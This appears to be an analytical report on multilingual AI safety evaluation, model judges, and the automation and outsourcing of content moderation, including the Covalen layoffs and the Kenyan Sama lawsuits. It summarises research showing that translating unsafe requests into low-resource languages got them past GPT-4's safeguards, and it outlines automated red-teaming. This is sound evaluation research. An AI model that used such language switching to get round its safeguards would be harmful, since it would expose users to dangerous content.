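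Even with 65 ratings of one conversation, split evenly between the two countries, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 25 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to look for patterns across many conversations. A client that collects three ratings per item without recording who gave them cannot look for such patterns.

*D3CODE*, by Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), collected judgments from more than 4,000 people in 21 countries on whether sentences from a pool of about 4,500 were offensive. The study grouped the countries into eight regions, balanced the raters by age and gender, and used a questionnaire to measure their moral values. Judgments varied substantially by region. Moral values helped explain the differences, especially how much raters cared about purity and about protecting others from harm. A rater's country therefore partly reflects beliefs that also vary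 among people in the same country.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics of their own choice and scored the answers. The ranking of the models depended partly on where the participants came from. But people from different countries also asked about different things, so the scores reflect differences in topic as well as taste.

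All three projects used English, so they show how English speakers in various countries judge English text. These people may have more schooling and more contact with American internet culture than their neighbors, so differences between whole populations could be larger than those the projects measured.

Country can change a verdict and still explain very little of the disagreement between raters. Suppose 60% of raters in one country and 40% in another call an answer harmful, with equal numbers of raters in each. Give every "harmful" rating a 1 and every "safe" rating a 0:

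variance of all ratings = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

variance between the countries' averages = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

share explained by country = 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 4%

Most raters in one country say "harmful" and most in the other say "safe", yet 96% of the variance in their ratings is between people in the same country. A panel of three random raters from the first country would vote "safe" 35% of the time, so a developer that hires three people per country and treats their majority as the national view will often get it wrong.

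Age and gender can be analyzed the same way, and the results depend heavily on the material. People may all agree about a bomb threat but differ by age over a joke about mothers-in-law. For some content, whether the annotator belongs to the targeted group matters more than any of these. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites another study, which found that annotators living outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated pictures of it as representative.

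### How safety varies by language

The best-known result is from 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach tested GPT-4. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that unsafe requests got past its safeguards less than 1% of the time in English and 79% in low-resource languages. The 79% overstates the danger in a typical language, because a request counted as a success if it worked in any one of several low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource ones to produce harmful content, even when the user wasn't trying to cause it. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) describes XSafety, an early test in ten languages, in which all four models tested gave more unsafe answers outside English.

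Newer tests find smaller gaps on average. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave 14 models the same 670 prompts in each of four languages, one of them English, and had another model score the answers. The published comparison is between English and all four languages together. Because English makes up a quarter of the combined score, the average for the other three languages is:

non-English score = (4 × combined score − English score) ÷ 3

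| Model | English | All four languages | Other three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

A score of 1 is safest. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.16 points lower outside English, rather than the 0.12 given in the published comparison, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored slightly higher outside English. Across the 12 models that scored below the maximum, the average gap between English and the other languages is just under 0.04.

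The model mattered much more than the language. GPT-5.5 gave safer answers in each of the four languages than Mistral Large gave in English. But two models with perfect scores could still differ on harder prompts, and averaging three languages can hide poor results in one of them, as can Anthropic's pooled figures.

Models may still be less safe in smaller languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages. The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali, but those are five and eight answers out of 75, too few to rank the languages. The English result doesn't prove that the model is perfectly safe in English either, because a model with a true failure rate of almost 4% would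 still produce no failures in 75 prompts about one time in 20.

The paper suggests that the gap is smaller than GPT-4's in 2023 because developers had two more years to train their models in other languages. That can't explain the smaller gap for this model, which Meta released less than a year after the GPT-4 test. The two studies also used different prompts and counted successes differently.

In India, *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers. Safety judgments for the same prompt were consistent across languages only 12.8% of the time. The rate can be this low even when most languages agree on most prompts. If all 12 judgments must match, and each language independently departs from the usual result one time in six, full agreement will occur on only about 11% of prompts. Some models refused harmless requests in low-resource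 scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe text.

A safety test needs to count wrongful refusals, because otherwise a model that refused every request in Kannada would get a perfect score and be useless to Kannada speakers. Anthropic counts them in its seven test languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests when run without extra instructions, and 0.34% of them on the company's chat service. These figures are pooled as well.

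A model can look safe in a language because it writes that language poorly. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* left out the prompts about copyrighted text because they turned out to measure capability instead of safety, since a model might fail to reproduce a novel in Swahili simply because it lacks the ability. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that bad grammar in a language the model barely knows can distort safety scores, and that tests looking only for refusals miss answers in which the model goes along with a user's dangerous belief. Some models could become more dangerous in Yoruba as they learn to write it better, even if their willingness to help with harmful requests stays the same.

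Research on the safety of large language models (LLMs) has mostly covered English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed almost 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They found that even widely used languages other than English got little attention and were rarely studied individually. Many papers on English did not name the language they covered.

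### What translated prompts can test

Translating an existing test is the cheapest way to add a language. It also allows a fair comparison between languages, because the model gets the same request in each one. If the model refuses in English but complies in Bengali, the language is the likely reason, provided the translation is good.

Lien and Vishwanath examined four Mandarin posts from a leaked Facebook document, along with the machine translations that Facebook gave its English-speaking reviewers. The software translated an insult meaning "You go die" as "Monkey". The researchers showed the originals to people in Taiwan and the translations to people in the United States, and the two groups differed significantly on whether the posts broke the rules.

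The two groups in that survey differed in country, language and the wording they read, so the results can't show how much of the difference in their answers came from translation. The groups also seem to have interpreted the task differently. Among the Americans, 36% objected to two or more of the harmless posts that the researchers included as a check, compared with 12% of the Taiwanese. The researchers excluded these people, but the remaining Americans and Taiwanese may still have had different ideas of what counts as a violation. Asking bilingual Taiwanese to judge both versions would isolate the effect of translation, though "monkey" is a clear failure regardless of the survey's results.

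Even a perfect translation carries over only the harms that the author of the English prompt thought of. An American list of ethnic slurs, translated into Tamil, contains no caste insults. Filters have the same problem, because developers often train them on translated examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* lists one filter that covers 17 languages and another that covers 119, and notes that their multilingual data relies heavily on machine translation from English. The number of languages a filter covers is a poor measure of how many local insults it detects. Researchers cited in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found that English-centered filters did much worse once prompts were fully adapted to African languages.

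Translated prompts are good for checking whether a known safeguard works in another language, but finding dangers specific to a place requires people who know that place.

### Regional and community projects

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, held a red-teaming challenge for nine Asian countries with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI. Fifty-four specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology tested four models in person, and more than 300 people took part online. The models came from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore. Participants wrote their own prompts, in English and in regional languages, to look for stereotypes familiar in their own countries.

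The exercise produced more successful attempts in regional languages than in English. These are counts, not failure rates, so the difference depends partly on how much time people spent testing in each language. The results are stronger evidence that the models repeated Asian stereotypes, but weaker evidence of how much safer they were in English.

Singapore led a separate joint test by government institutes, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and both people and an AI model graded the answers.

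The models' safeguards varied by language and by type of harm, and so did the reliability of the model judge. The institutes recommended that future tests adapt translations to local culture and give human graders clearer guidelines. Their tests used native speakers and a mostly shared set of questions, a design that suits comparison between countries but limits what each country can learn about itself.

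Two Indian projects gave more of the work to paid data workers. Both involved Microsoft Research India and Karya, a company that offers digital work to people with few opportunities. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), Watts, Gumma and colleagues compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, using about 90,000 human judgments and 30,000 from a model. Native speakers helped write the culturally specific questions. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did best in most languages. The project measured the general quality of answers more than their safety.

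Its successor, Samiksha, involved local people from the beginning. Between June and August 2025, Hamna and colleagues interviewed five Indian civil society organizations working in healthcare, four of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask about health and what can go wrong. The researchers turned the answers into instructions for 15 data workers, who wrote questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam from their own experience and graded three models' replies. Health questions in India can involve stigma, family pressure and a lack of local clinics, which a medical entrance exam translated from English does not cover.

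The workers earned 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 rupees for each reply they graded. At a hypothetical five minutes per reply, a grader would have made 240 rupees an hour, or about $2.80. Although the project was meant to give workers a voice, it paid them by the piece, which gave them an incentive to hurry.

All 15 workers were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 had been to university. They probably understood a villager's worries about a clinic better than an engineer in California would, but they were not representative of India's population. The civil society organizations partly made up for this, since many of them work with poor and rural people.

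It is hard to trace any change in a released model to these four projects. They produced scores, test questions and advice on method, and none let its testers require a correction. In the government exercise, even a willing developer could not have updated the copies of the models that people had already downloaded. A company that commissions such a project could promise in advance to fix each serious problem the testers find or explain why it won't.

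### Model judges in languages they read badly

Samiksha used model judges alongside its data workers. The model judges gave very consistent scores that fell within a narrow range. The workers' scores varied more, and the workers paid closer attention to wording, missing information and small factual differences. Some of the variation among workers is surely noise, but a judge that gives nearly every answer the same score isn't much help in finding the bad ones.

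In the PARIKSHA project, the model used as a judge agreed with people fairly well when choosing the better of two answers, but less well when scoring one answer on its own. Agreement was worst in Bengali and Odia. Safety tests mostly require judging answers on their own, to decide whether a particular answer is dangerous. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study of 28 languages in which models used as judges had trouble with harm that depended on context, such as subtle insults and bias.

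A weak judge can make a model look safer than it is. The measured rate of unsafe answers is:

measured rate = true rate × share of unsafe answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers wrongly flagged

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in both English and Swahili, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in each. If the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers in English, the measured rate there is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 9.9%. If it catches only 60% in Swahili, the measured rate is 6.9%. The model would appear safer in Swahili only because the judge misses more unsafe answers in that language.

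Labeling mistakes can also exaggerate a gap. The highest rate in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* is 24%, or six of 25 answers, for one group of Yoruba prompts. A small model labeled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the labels. If two of the six were labeled wrongly, the rate would fall to 16%.

Developers can check the judge without grading every answer by hand, by having a native speaker read a random sample of the answers it rated safe. If 300 such answers in Swahili contained no unsafe ones, then unsafe answers would probably make up less than 1% of all the Swahili answers the judge rated safe. At three minutes each, the reading would take 15 hours, which is little work for a company that wants to offer a product to Swahili speakers. The developer would need to repeat the check for each language, because a judge that works well in French may still fail in Yoruba.

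### Standards that should not vary

Some safety standards should be the same everywhere. A model should not help anyone build a biological weapon or sexually exploit a child, regardless of local opinion. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 effectively challenged attempts to normalize child marriage while acknowledging the practice's underlying causes. A local panel in a place where child marriage is common might have wrongly preferred a more accommodating answer.

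This is a strong objection to letting national majorities define harm. A majority can fail to notice the harm it does to a minority, as the discussion of Dalit images showed, or can approve of it. Adopting the majority's view could also silence people who criticize their religion or government, as with local moderation rules.

Even a universal rule needs local knowledge to work. A filter that enforces a ban on helping with child exploitation will miss requests that use local slang it doesn't recognize. As with moderators' labels, the developer can keep one rule for everyone and let native speakers write the test prompts and judge whether the model's answers break the rule.

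Other harms exist only in a particular place. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites Aakanksha and colleagues (2024), who collected red-teaming prompts in several languages and separated harms recognized worldwide from those that depend on local context. The people targeted by a local insult are the best guides to what it means, and their views should count for more than the average opinion nationwide. The developer still has to decide, as with English slurs, whether the model may explain the word to a historian or put it in a novelist's dialogue.

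## What happens as models and in-house staff take over the work

By June 2026, AI tools handled half of Meta's content review, and the company wanted to raise that share to 90% by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) takes both figures from the Financial Times. Despite the headline, the figures describe review tasks, not staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that the target covers only specific content formats. If the volume of material stayed the same, reaching the target would mean people made 80% fewer decisions. The number of reviewers might fall by less, since the cases left to them probably take longer to review.

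### How each task is automated

A conventional filter needs new labeled examples to learn a new rule, but a large language model can work from the written rule. The company puts its policy and the post into a prompt, and the model returns a decision. When the policy changes, staff edit the text. If the prompt includes the surrounding messages, the model may also recognize that "next time I won't brake" comes from a crime novel. Meta's new moderation tools use such models, according to Bloomberg Government. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes an earlier, narrower use, in which language models took posts out of the human review queue when Meta was sure the posts broke no rule.

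A model judge replaces a rater in much the same way. It receives the guidelines, a user's request and one or more answers, and returns a score or a preference. Developers first run it on answers that people have already rated and rewrite its instructions where its ratings differ from theirs. The judge can then grade far more answers than a team of raters could read. If developers train a chatbot on the judge's scores, the chatbot learns the judge's mistakes too.

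In automated red teaming, one model writes test prompts from a description of a risk, the chatbot under test answers them, and a judge grades the answers. Successful prompts serve as examples for the next batch. Nobody has to spend days pretending to be suicidal, as Covalen's annotators did. But a thousand generated prompts may contain only a few distinct ideas, and a judge that doesn't recognize a local insult will record a successful attack as a failure.

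People still write the rules, check samples of the models' decisions and label content that is new to the models, such as new slang or posts about a new war. Meta (2026) promised that people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, including reports to the police and appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled. Four months later, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to an AI system.

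### How closely models match human judgments

In their Twitter audit, Tonneau and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tweets in eight languages, with no worked examples, and compared its hate speech judgments with native speakers' labels. The model caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many that weren't hateful. As with ranking, results were especially poor in non-European languages, and they were worse in English than in several other European languages.

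Part of the difficulty is that hate speech is rare, at about 290 tweets in every 100,000 in the audit. Suppose a judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest:

hateful tweets flagged: 290 × 0.9 = 261

other tweets flagged: 99,710 × 0.01 = 997

share of flags that are right: 261 ÷ (261 + 997) = 21%

If the platform deleted everything this judge flagged, about four in five deletions would be mistakes. Yet the judge's labels would match people's on 99.0% of all tweets, and a judge that never flagged anything would match on 99.7%. High overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that a model can replace moderators, unless the company also publishes how much harmful material the model catches and how many of its flags are right.

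Software is much better at ranking posts for people to review. The best filter for each language placed about half the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of its ranking. A moderator reading that slice would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Many of the filters' errors were crude tweets that attacked no protected group, or tweets that quoted hate to discuss it. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms should use AI to sort posts and leave the decisions to people.

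That conclusion may not last. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, and a model that sees the whole conversation could do better than one that sees a single tweet. The annotators also agreed only moderately, which limits how closely any model could match them. The audit does not cover chatbot answers. In the Indian projects, which did, a model judge matched people least well in Bengali and Odia.

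Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that in Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than its existing methods and found 10% more violations. In its March announcement, Meta said that its newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. These figures are relative, so a 13% reduction could mean 87 errors per thousand decisions instead of 100, or 8.7 instead of 10. Meta gave no results by language and did not explain how it established the right answers. If it used its own answer key, a model that repeated the key's errors would get full marks, as Worker B nearly did on the local threats.

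Meta will now also use AI to estimate how much harmful content remains on its platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). These estimates depend heavily on who labels the sample. After Meta improved its reviewers' training and workflow, its estimate of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because the reviewers labeled the samples differently. If similar models remove posts and measure what is left, a threat that both miss will stay online and be left out of the estimate.

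### The Covalen layoffs

On April 27, 2026, Covalen told its Dublin staff that 720 jobs were at risk, including more than 500 in annotation. An earlier round, announced in November, had ended in about 300 redundancies, according to Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026). The new cuts threatened more than a third of the Dublin workforce. A worker told The Journal that managers attributed them to a change in "business conditions" and stressed that performance was not the reason. The proposed total later fell to 704, according to RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts*.

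Covalen offered only the legal minimum severance, which The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike* describes as two weeks' pay per year of service, capped at €600 a week, for people with at least two years in the job. About 400 workers would get nothing, and 58 of them were only weeks short of qualifying. The Communications Workers' Union (CWU) put average pay for AI workers at outsourcing firms like Covalen at about €32,000 a year, so someone on that salary with three years' service would get about €3,600. Meta was cutting 350 of its own Irish staff at the same time, and The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026) reports that they would get 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks per year of service. With the same salary and service, that comes to about €13,500.

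Union members had already struck in January over the earlier cuts, pay and union recognition. CWU's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026) accused Covalen of trying to dismiss some people just before they reached two years of service. In May, more than 100 members voted for further strikes. They stopped work on May 15 and protested outside parliament on May 22. A week later they protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters, where a union official said that outsourced workers could not go on being "the shock absorbers for the AI transition" (RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*). Covalen said it was consulting the affected teams and following the required process.

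A Meta policy made it harder for these workers to find new jobs. For at least six months after leaving one Meta contractor, they could not work on Meta projects at another. The Irish Times reported that some had job offers withdrawn because of the policy. Industry sources told the newspaper that such bars are standard and that contractors could still hire these people for other clients. The union replied that much of the available work is for Meta. The policy is particularly hard on migrants with Irish employment permits, whose six-month deadline for finding a job could pass before the bar ends.

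The evidence does not establish that AI took these jobs. Meta said it would rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement, the moderators' work, as it deployed more advanced AI, but most of the threatened jobs were in annotation. Model judges may have replaced the annotators, or Meta may have moved their work or no longer needed it. The union blames Meta's AI spending, which Meta planned to raise to as much as $135 billion in 2026. Meta gave its own employees a similar reason for their layoffs, but it denies that it is automating moderation to pay for AI, according to heise online.

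### Where else the work is going

Elsewhere in Europe, moderation jobs have disappeared for several reasons. The outsourcing firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta (The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026)). In January 2025, Meta had limited its automated searches to the most serious kinds of violations, which may have left its contractors with less to review even without better software. TikTok cited new technology when it announced 300 job cuts in Dublin in July 2026, but it also mentioned "business partnerships", which RMIT interprets as possible outsourcing. According to Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026), platforms are moving part of the work as well as automating it. Jobs cut in Dublin or Barcelona can therefore be replaced by jobs somewhere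 cheaper.

Meta has moved some labeling in-house, to engineers it drafted into its Applied AI unit. By June 2026, weeks after Covalen's announcement, staff were calling the unit "the gulag", and one employee hijacked a company-wide livestream to insult an executive, Stan reports. Nothing published shows that the engineers took over Covalen's tasks, though the timing would fit. Given the engineers' salaries, Meta probably did not do this to save money on labels. It may have wanted skills its contractors lacked, or it may have had engineers to spare.

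Demand is also shifting toward experts. RMIT cites The Economist's observation that advertisements for annotators with PhDs are now "fairly common". Few of the people who lost jobs at Covalen can move into this work, because their experience with conversations about suicide does not qualify them to check answers in subjects such as chemistry.

Even specialist suppliers are cutting staff. In early December 2026, Scale AI laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which helps leading AI companies refine and evaluate their models. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, suggests that the AI companies are doing more of this work themselves, but offers no direct evidence. Scale AI said it was still investing in the business and was restructuring the team to suit its clients' changing needs.

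Several clients that compete with Meta paused their orders with Scale AI after Meta invested in it in 2025. A month later Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 contractors, and its interim chief executive blamed hiring too many people too quickly (OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*). The company has since turned toward business and government customers. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) links this change to its choice of a new chief executive. The December cuts could reflect any of these pressures, and they fell on Scale AI's employees, so they reveal little about demand for the contractors who do the rating.

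### Two forecasts

Optimists expect software to take over the traumatic and badly paid work and leave people with fewer but better jobs. Their case is strongest where platforms never hired enough people. X's Spanish-speaking moderators could have reviewed only about one tweet in 7,000, so a mediocre model that reads every tweet may protect users better. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its old ones covered about 80 languages. It also plans to use software for the repetitive review of graphic content, which would spare moderators some of their most distressing work.

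Pessimists expect the jobs and local knowledge to disappear and a smaller group to be left with the worst cases. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from APC, argues that communities in the Global South will suffer most from the cuts, because weak moderation there has already helped online abuse turn into persecution offline. Covalen's workers point out that people often disguise child abuse imagery to get past software.

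Automation's effect on a moderator's exposure depends on which posts it removes from the queue. Suppose a moderator reviews 400 posts a day, 40 of them disturbing, and software then clears three quarters of the harmless posts but none of the disturbing ones. Disturbing posts now make up 31% of the queue, so a moderator still reviewing 400 posts a day sees about 123 of them. The company needs only a third as many moderators, but together they see as much disturbing material as the full team did. Exposure would fall if the software instead handled clearly violent posts, such as beheadings, and left people to judge ambiguous jokes. Meta has described both uses, so its plans alone don't show whether its moderators' exposure will fall. Employers could find out by recording how many disturbing posts each remaining moderator sees per day, and by testing moderators' mental health before and after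 the change.

Average pay would be a misleading measure of the wage gap, because it can rise without anyone earning more. If a company employs 90 labelers at $2 an hour and ten experts at $40, the average is $5.80. If it dismisses 80 of the labelers, the average rises to $21. It would be better to follow the people who lost their jobs and see what they earn a year later. So far the pessimists have the better evidence on this point, since most of the Covalen workers facing redundancy stood to leave with no severance, and nothing suggests that many had expert work waiting for them.

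The loss of local knowledge is harder to detect, because the people who would notice a model's mistakes have left. A model trained on Kenyan moderators' decisions keeps some of what they knew, but that knowledge goes out of date as slang changes. A platform could pay a few speakers of each language to label a random sample of posts every month, including posts the software left online. If errors rose in Swahili after the layoffs but fell in English, that would suggest the platform still needed the people it dismissed.

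## Who is legally answerable, and what workers have won

Facebook's moderators in Nairobi used Meta's software and applied Meta's rules, but their employment contracts were with Sama. A moderator with a complaint can sue Sama, which may have little money, or Meta, which can reply that it never hired the moderator. The client and the vendor can also blame each other, as OpenAI and Sama did over the illegal images.

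Sama has accepted in the Kenyan courts that it was the moderators' employer, which supports Meta's defense. That became a serious problem for the moderators in 2026, when Sama began to liquidate.

### Daniel Motaung's case

Daniel Motaung, a South African, sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi in May 2022 for himself and other Facebook moderators. He alleges human trafficking, union busting, irregular pay and poor mental health support. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he says that he earned about $2.20 an hour and that the job advertisements did not warn of the extreme content. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate".

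Both companies tried to end the case before trial. Sama argued that Motaung, a foreigner living outside Kenya, had no right to sue there or to represent people he did not name. Meta argued that its companies, registered in the United States and Ireland, did no business in Kenya and were not subject to its constitution. Motaung's lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook earns money from millions of Kenyan users and that Meta pays Kenya's digital services tax. Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) sets out both sides' arguments.

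In February 2023 Judge Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, describes the ruling as accepting the argument that Meta was a party to Motaung's employment contract. The passage that the appeal judges later quoted makes a narrower point. In it, Gakeri thought it fair to give Motaung a chance to serve the court papers on Meta properly, instead of dropping Meta over a procedural fault. In January 2024, 20 months after Motaung sued, he allowed the papers to be served on Meta abroad.

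### The dismissed moderators

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop doing moderation and concentrate on labeling. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Sama cited the economic climate. Forty-three moderators went to court in March, and more than 130 others soon joined them. They called the redundancies a sham and retaliation for Motaung's case, and claimed that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Sama answered that it had not singled anyone out, because it was abolishing every moderator's job. Majorel said it alone decided whom to hire.

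On June 2, 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the moderators' principal employer. Meta provided the work and the digital workspace, supervised performance through software, and used the resulting measurements to calculate pay. Sama recruited and trained people, gave them an office and handled personnel matters, so Ongaya treated it as Meta's agent. He reached this view without the outsourcing contract, which would have shown how the companies divided their duties. Sama claimed that another contractor, which the judge called anonymous, stood between it and Meta.

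Ongaya ordered Meta and Sama to keep the moderators' contracts in force until the trial and to provide psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling". He also barred Meta from engaging other moderators for eastern and southern Africa unless it kept these.

Three appeal judges then issued two judgments on September 20, 2024. In the first, they refused to release Meta from either case. They said a full hearing was needed to settle two questions of fact, whether Meta did business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators. In the second, Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), they set aside Ongaya's entire ruling because he had in effect written a final judgment before hearing the evidence. The moderators could therefore continue to sue Meta in Kenya, but they no longer had a ruling that Meta employed them. Nothias still cites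 the 2023 finding without mentioning that the appeal court overturned it.

The moderators had also tried mediation, led by a former chief justice. It failed in 2023, and Mutemi accused the companies of buying time. That December a judge rejected a claim that Meta was in contempt of court over the moderators' pay, as JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023) reports.

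The case was postponed again in February 2026, allAfrica reported, but moved closer to trial in April, when the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to answer questions about a sworn statement. The moderators dispute the statement's claims that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The court also summoned witnesses for Sama and refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. O'Hanlon's answers could matter a great deal because Ongaya's finding depended on how closely Meta controlled the work.

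Reports of how much money the moderators want vary enormously. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives $1.6 billion, which would be more than $8 million each. Majorel's lawyer told the appeal court that the moderators sought one million shillings each in damages, or about $7,750. The larger figure probably comes from a different lawsuit, over hate speech in Ethiopia, in which the claimants want a fund of 1.6 billion for victims.

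### The claim over smart-glasses footage

*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a newer claim by thirty former Sama workers against Sama and Meta. Some of their work involved labeling video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train AI. One worker, whom the court papers call MAE, says the first day's queue contained only sexual material, which was not in the job description. When MAE objected, Sama allegedly gave MAE a non-disclosure agreement to sign. MAE also says the material included sexual and violent content involving children.

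The workers claim that Sama threatened staff after information about the glasses project leaked, then made them redundant to obstruct their complaints. In March 2026 Sama had told staff not to speak to journalists about the company or its clients. Retaliation may be hard to prove, because Sama dismissed more than 1,000 people at about the same time and attributed the cuts to the loss of a Meta contract.

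The group wants the court to cancel the non-disclosure agreements and award 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). Muthoni also gives the claim as 100 million shillings per person, which would be 3 billion for 30 people. Even the lower total is far more than Sama can probably pay.

### The people whom moderation failed

In December 2022, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute, sued Meta over its handling of hate speech during the Tigray war. One of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, is the son of a chemistry professor who was attacked in Facebook posts and then killed by gunmen outside his home. The claimants want Meta to hire enough moderators who know the languages and the local situation.

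Kenya's High Court agreed to hear the case partly because Facebook's moderation center was in Nairobi when the claimants filed suit, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). The case was due back in court on November 12, 2026, for arguments about new evidence. The jurisdiction ruling could give platforms a legal reason to avoid opening moderation offices in countries whose courts might then claim authority over them.

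### How Sama came to an end

After it stopped moderating, Sama kept labeling data for Meta until Meta ended that contract too, in April 2026. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, and on April 16 it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta program (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). The workers got six days' notice, according to *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (Booth, 2026). A month earlier, according to the same article, reports had described Kenyan annotators watching smart-glasses footage of people using the toilet or having sex.

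Kenya's Employment Act sets minimum severance at 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. A worker on Sama's lowest salary with three years' service would therefore get about 46,000 shillings, or $360. A worker on Covalen's average salary with the same service would get about ten times as much.

Sama had no other client ready to take on the displaced staff, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub*. On November 9, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets.

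Lawsuits cost money to defend and can frighten off clients, so Sama's explanation may be partly right. But Sama had also lost a major source of income seven months earlier, and the Kenyan moderators' main cases had not yet reached a full trial or led to damages, so the letter to creditors is weak evidence that the workers' claims alone brought the company down.

### What workers can recover from a liquidated vendor

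Winning against Sama may now be worth very little. In a liquidation, someone sells the company's assets and divides the money among its creditors in an order set by law. Ordinary creditors share what remains:

share of each debt paid = (money from assets − costs and higher-ranking debts) ÷ ordinary creditors' claims

A large award against an insolvent company can produce a small payment. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company's assets bring in $3 million, costs and higher-ranking debts take $2 million, and ordinary creditors claim $20 million. The remaining $1 million covers 5% of each ordinary creditor's claim, so a moderator with an award of one million shillings would receive 50,000, or about $390.

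If the Kenyan company is in liquidation, Kenya's Insolvency Act gives unpaid wages and redundancy pay some priority, up to a limit. Damages for psychological harm would normally rank with ordinary debts, and the moderators have not yet proved that anyone owes them such damages. If the American parent is in liquidation, different rules apply, and the two companies' assets may be separate.

The process can also be slow. allAfrica reported in October 2026 that creditors of Banda Homes, a Kenyan property firm whose insolvency case began in 2021, were about to meet its liquidator again.

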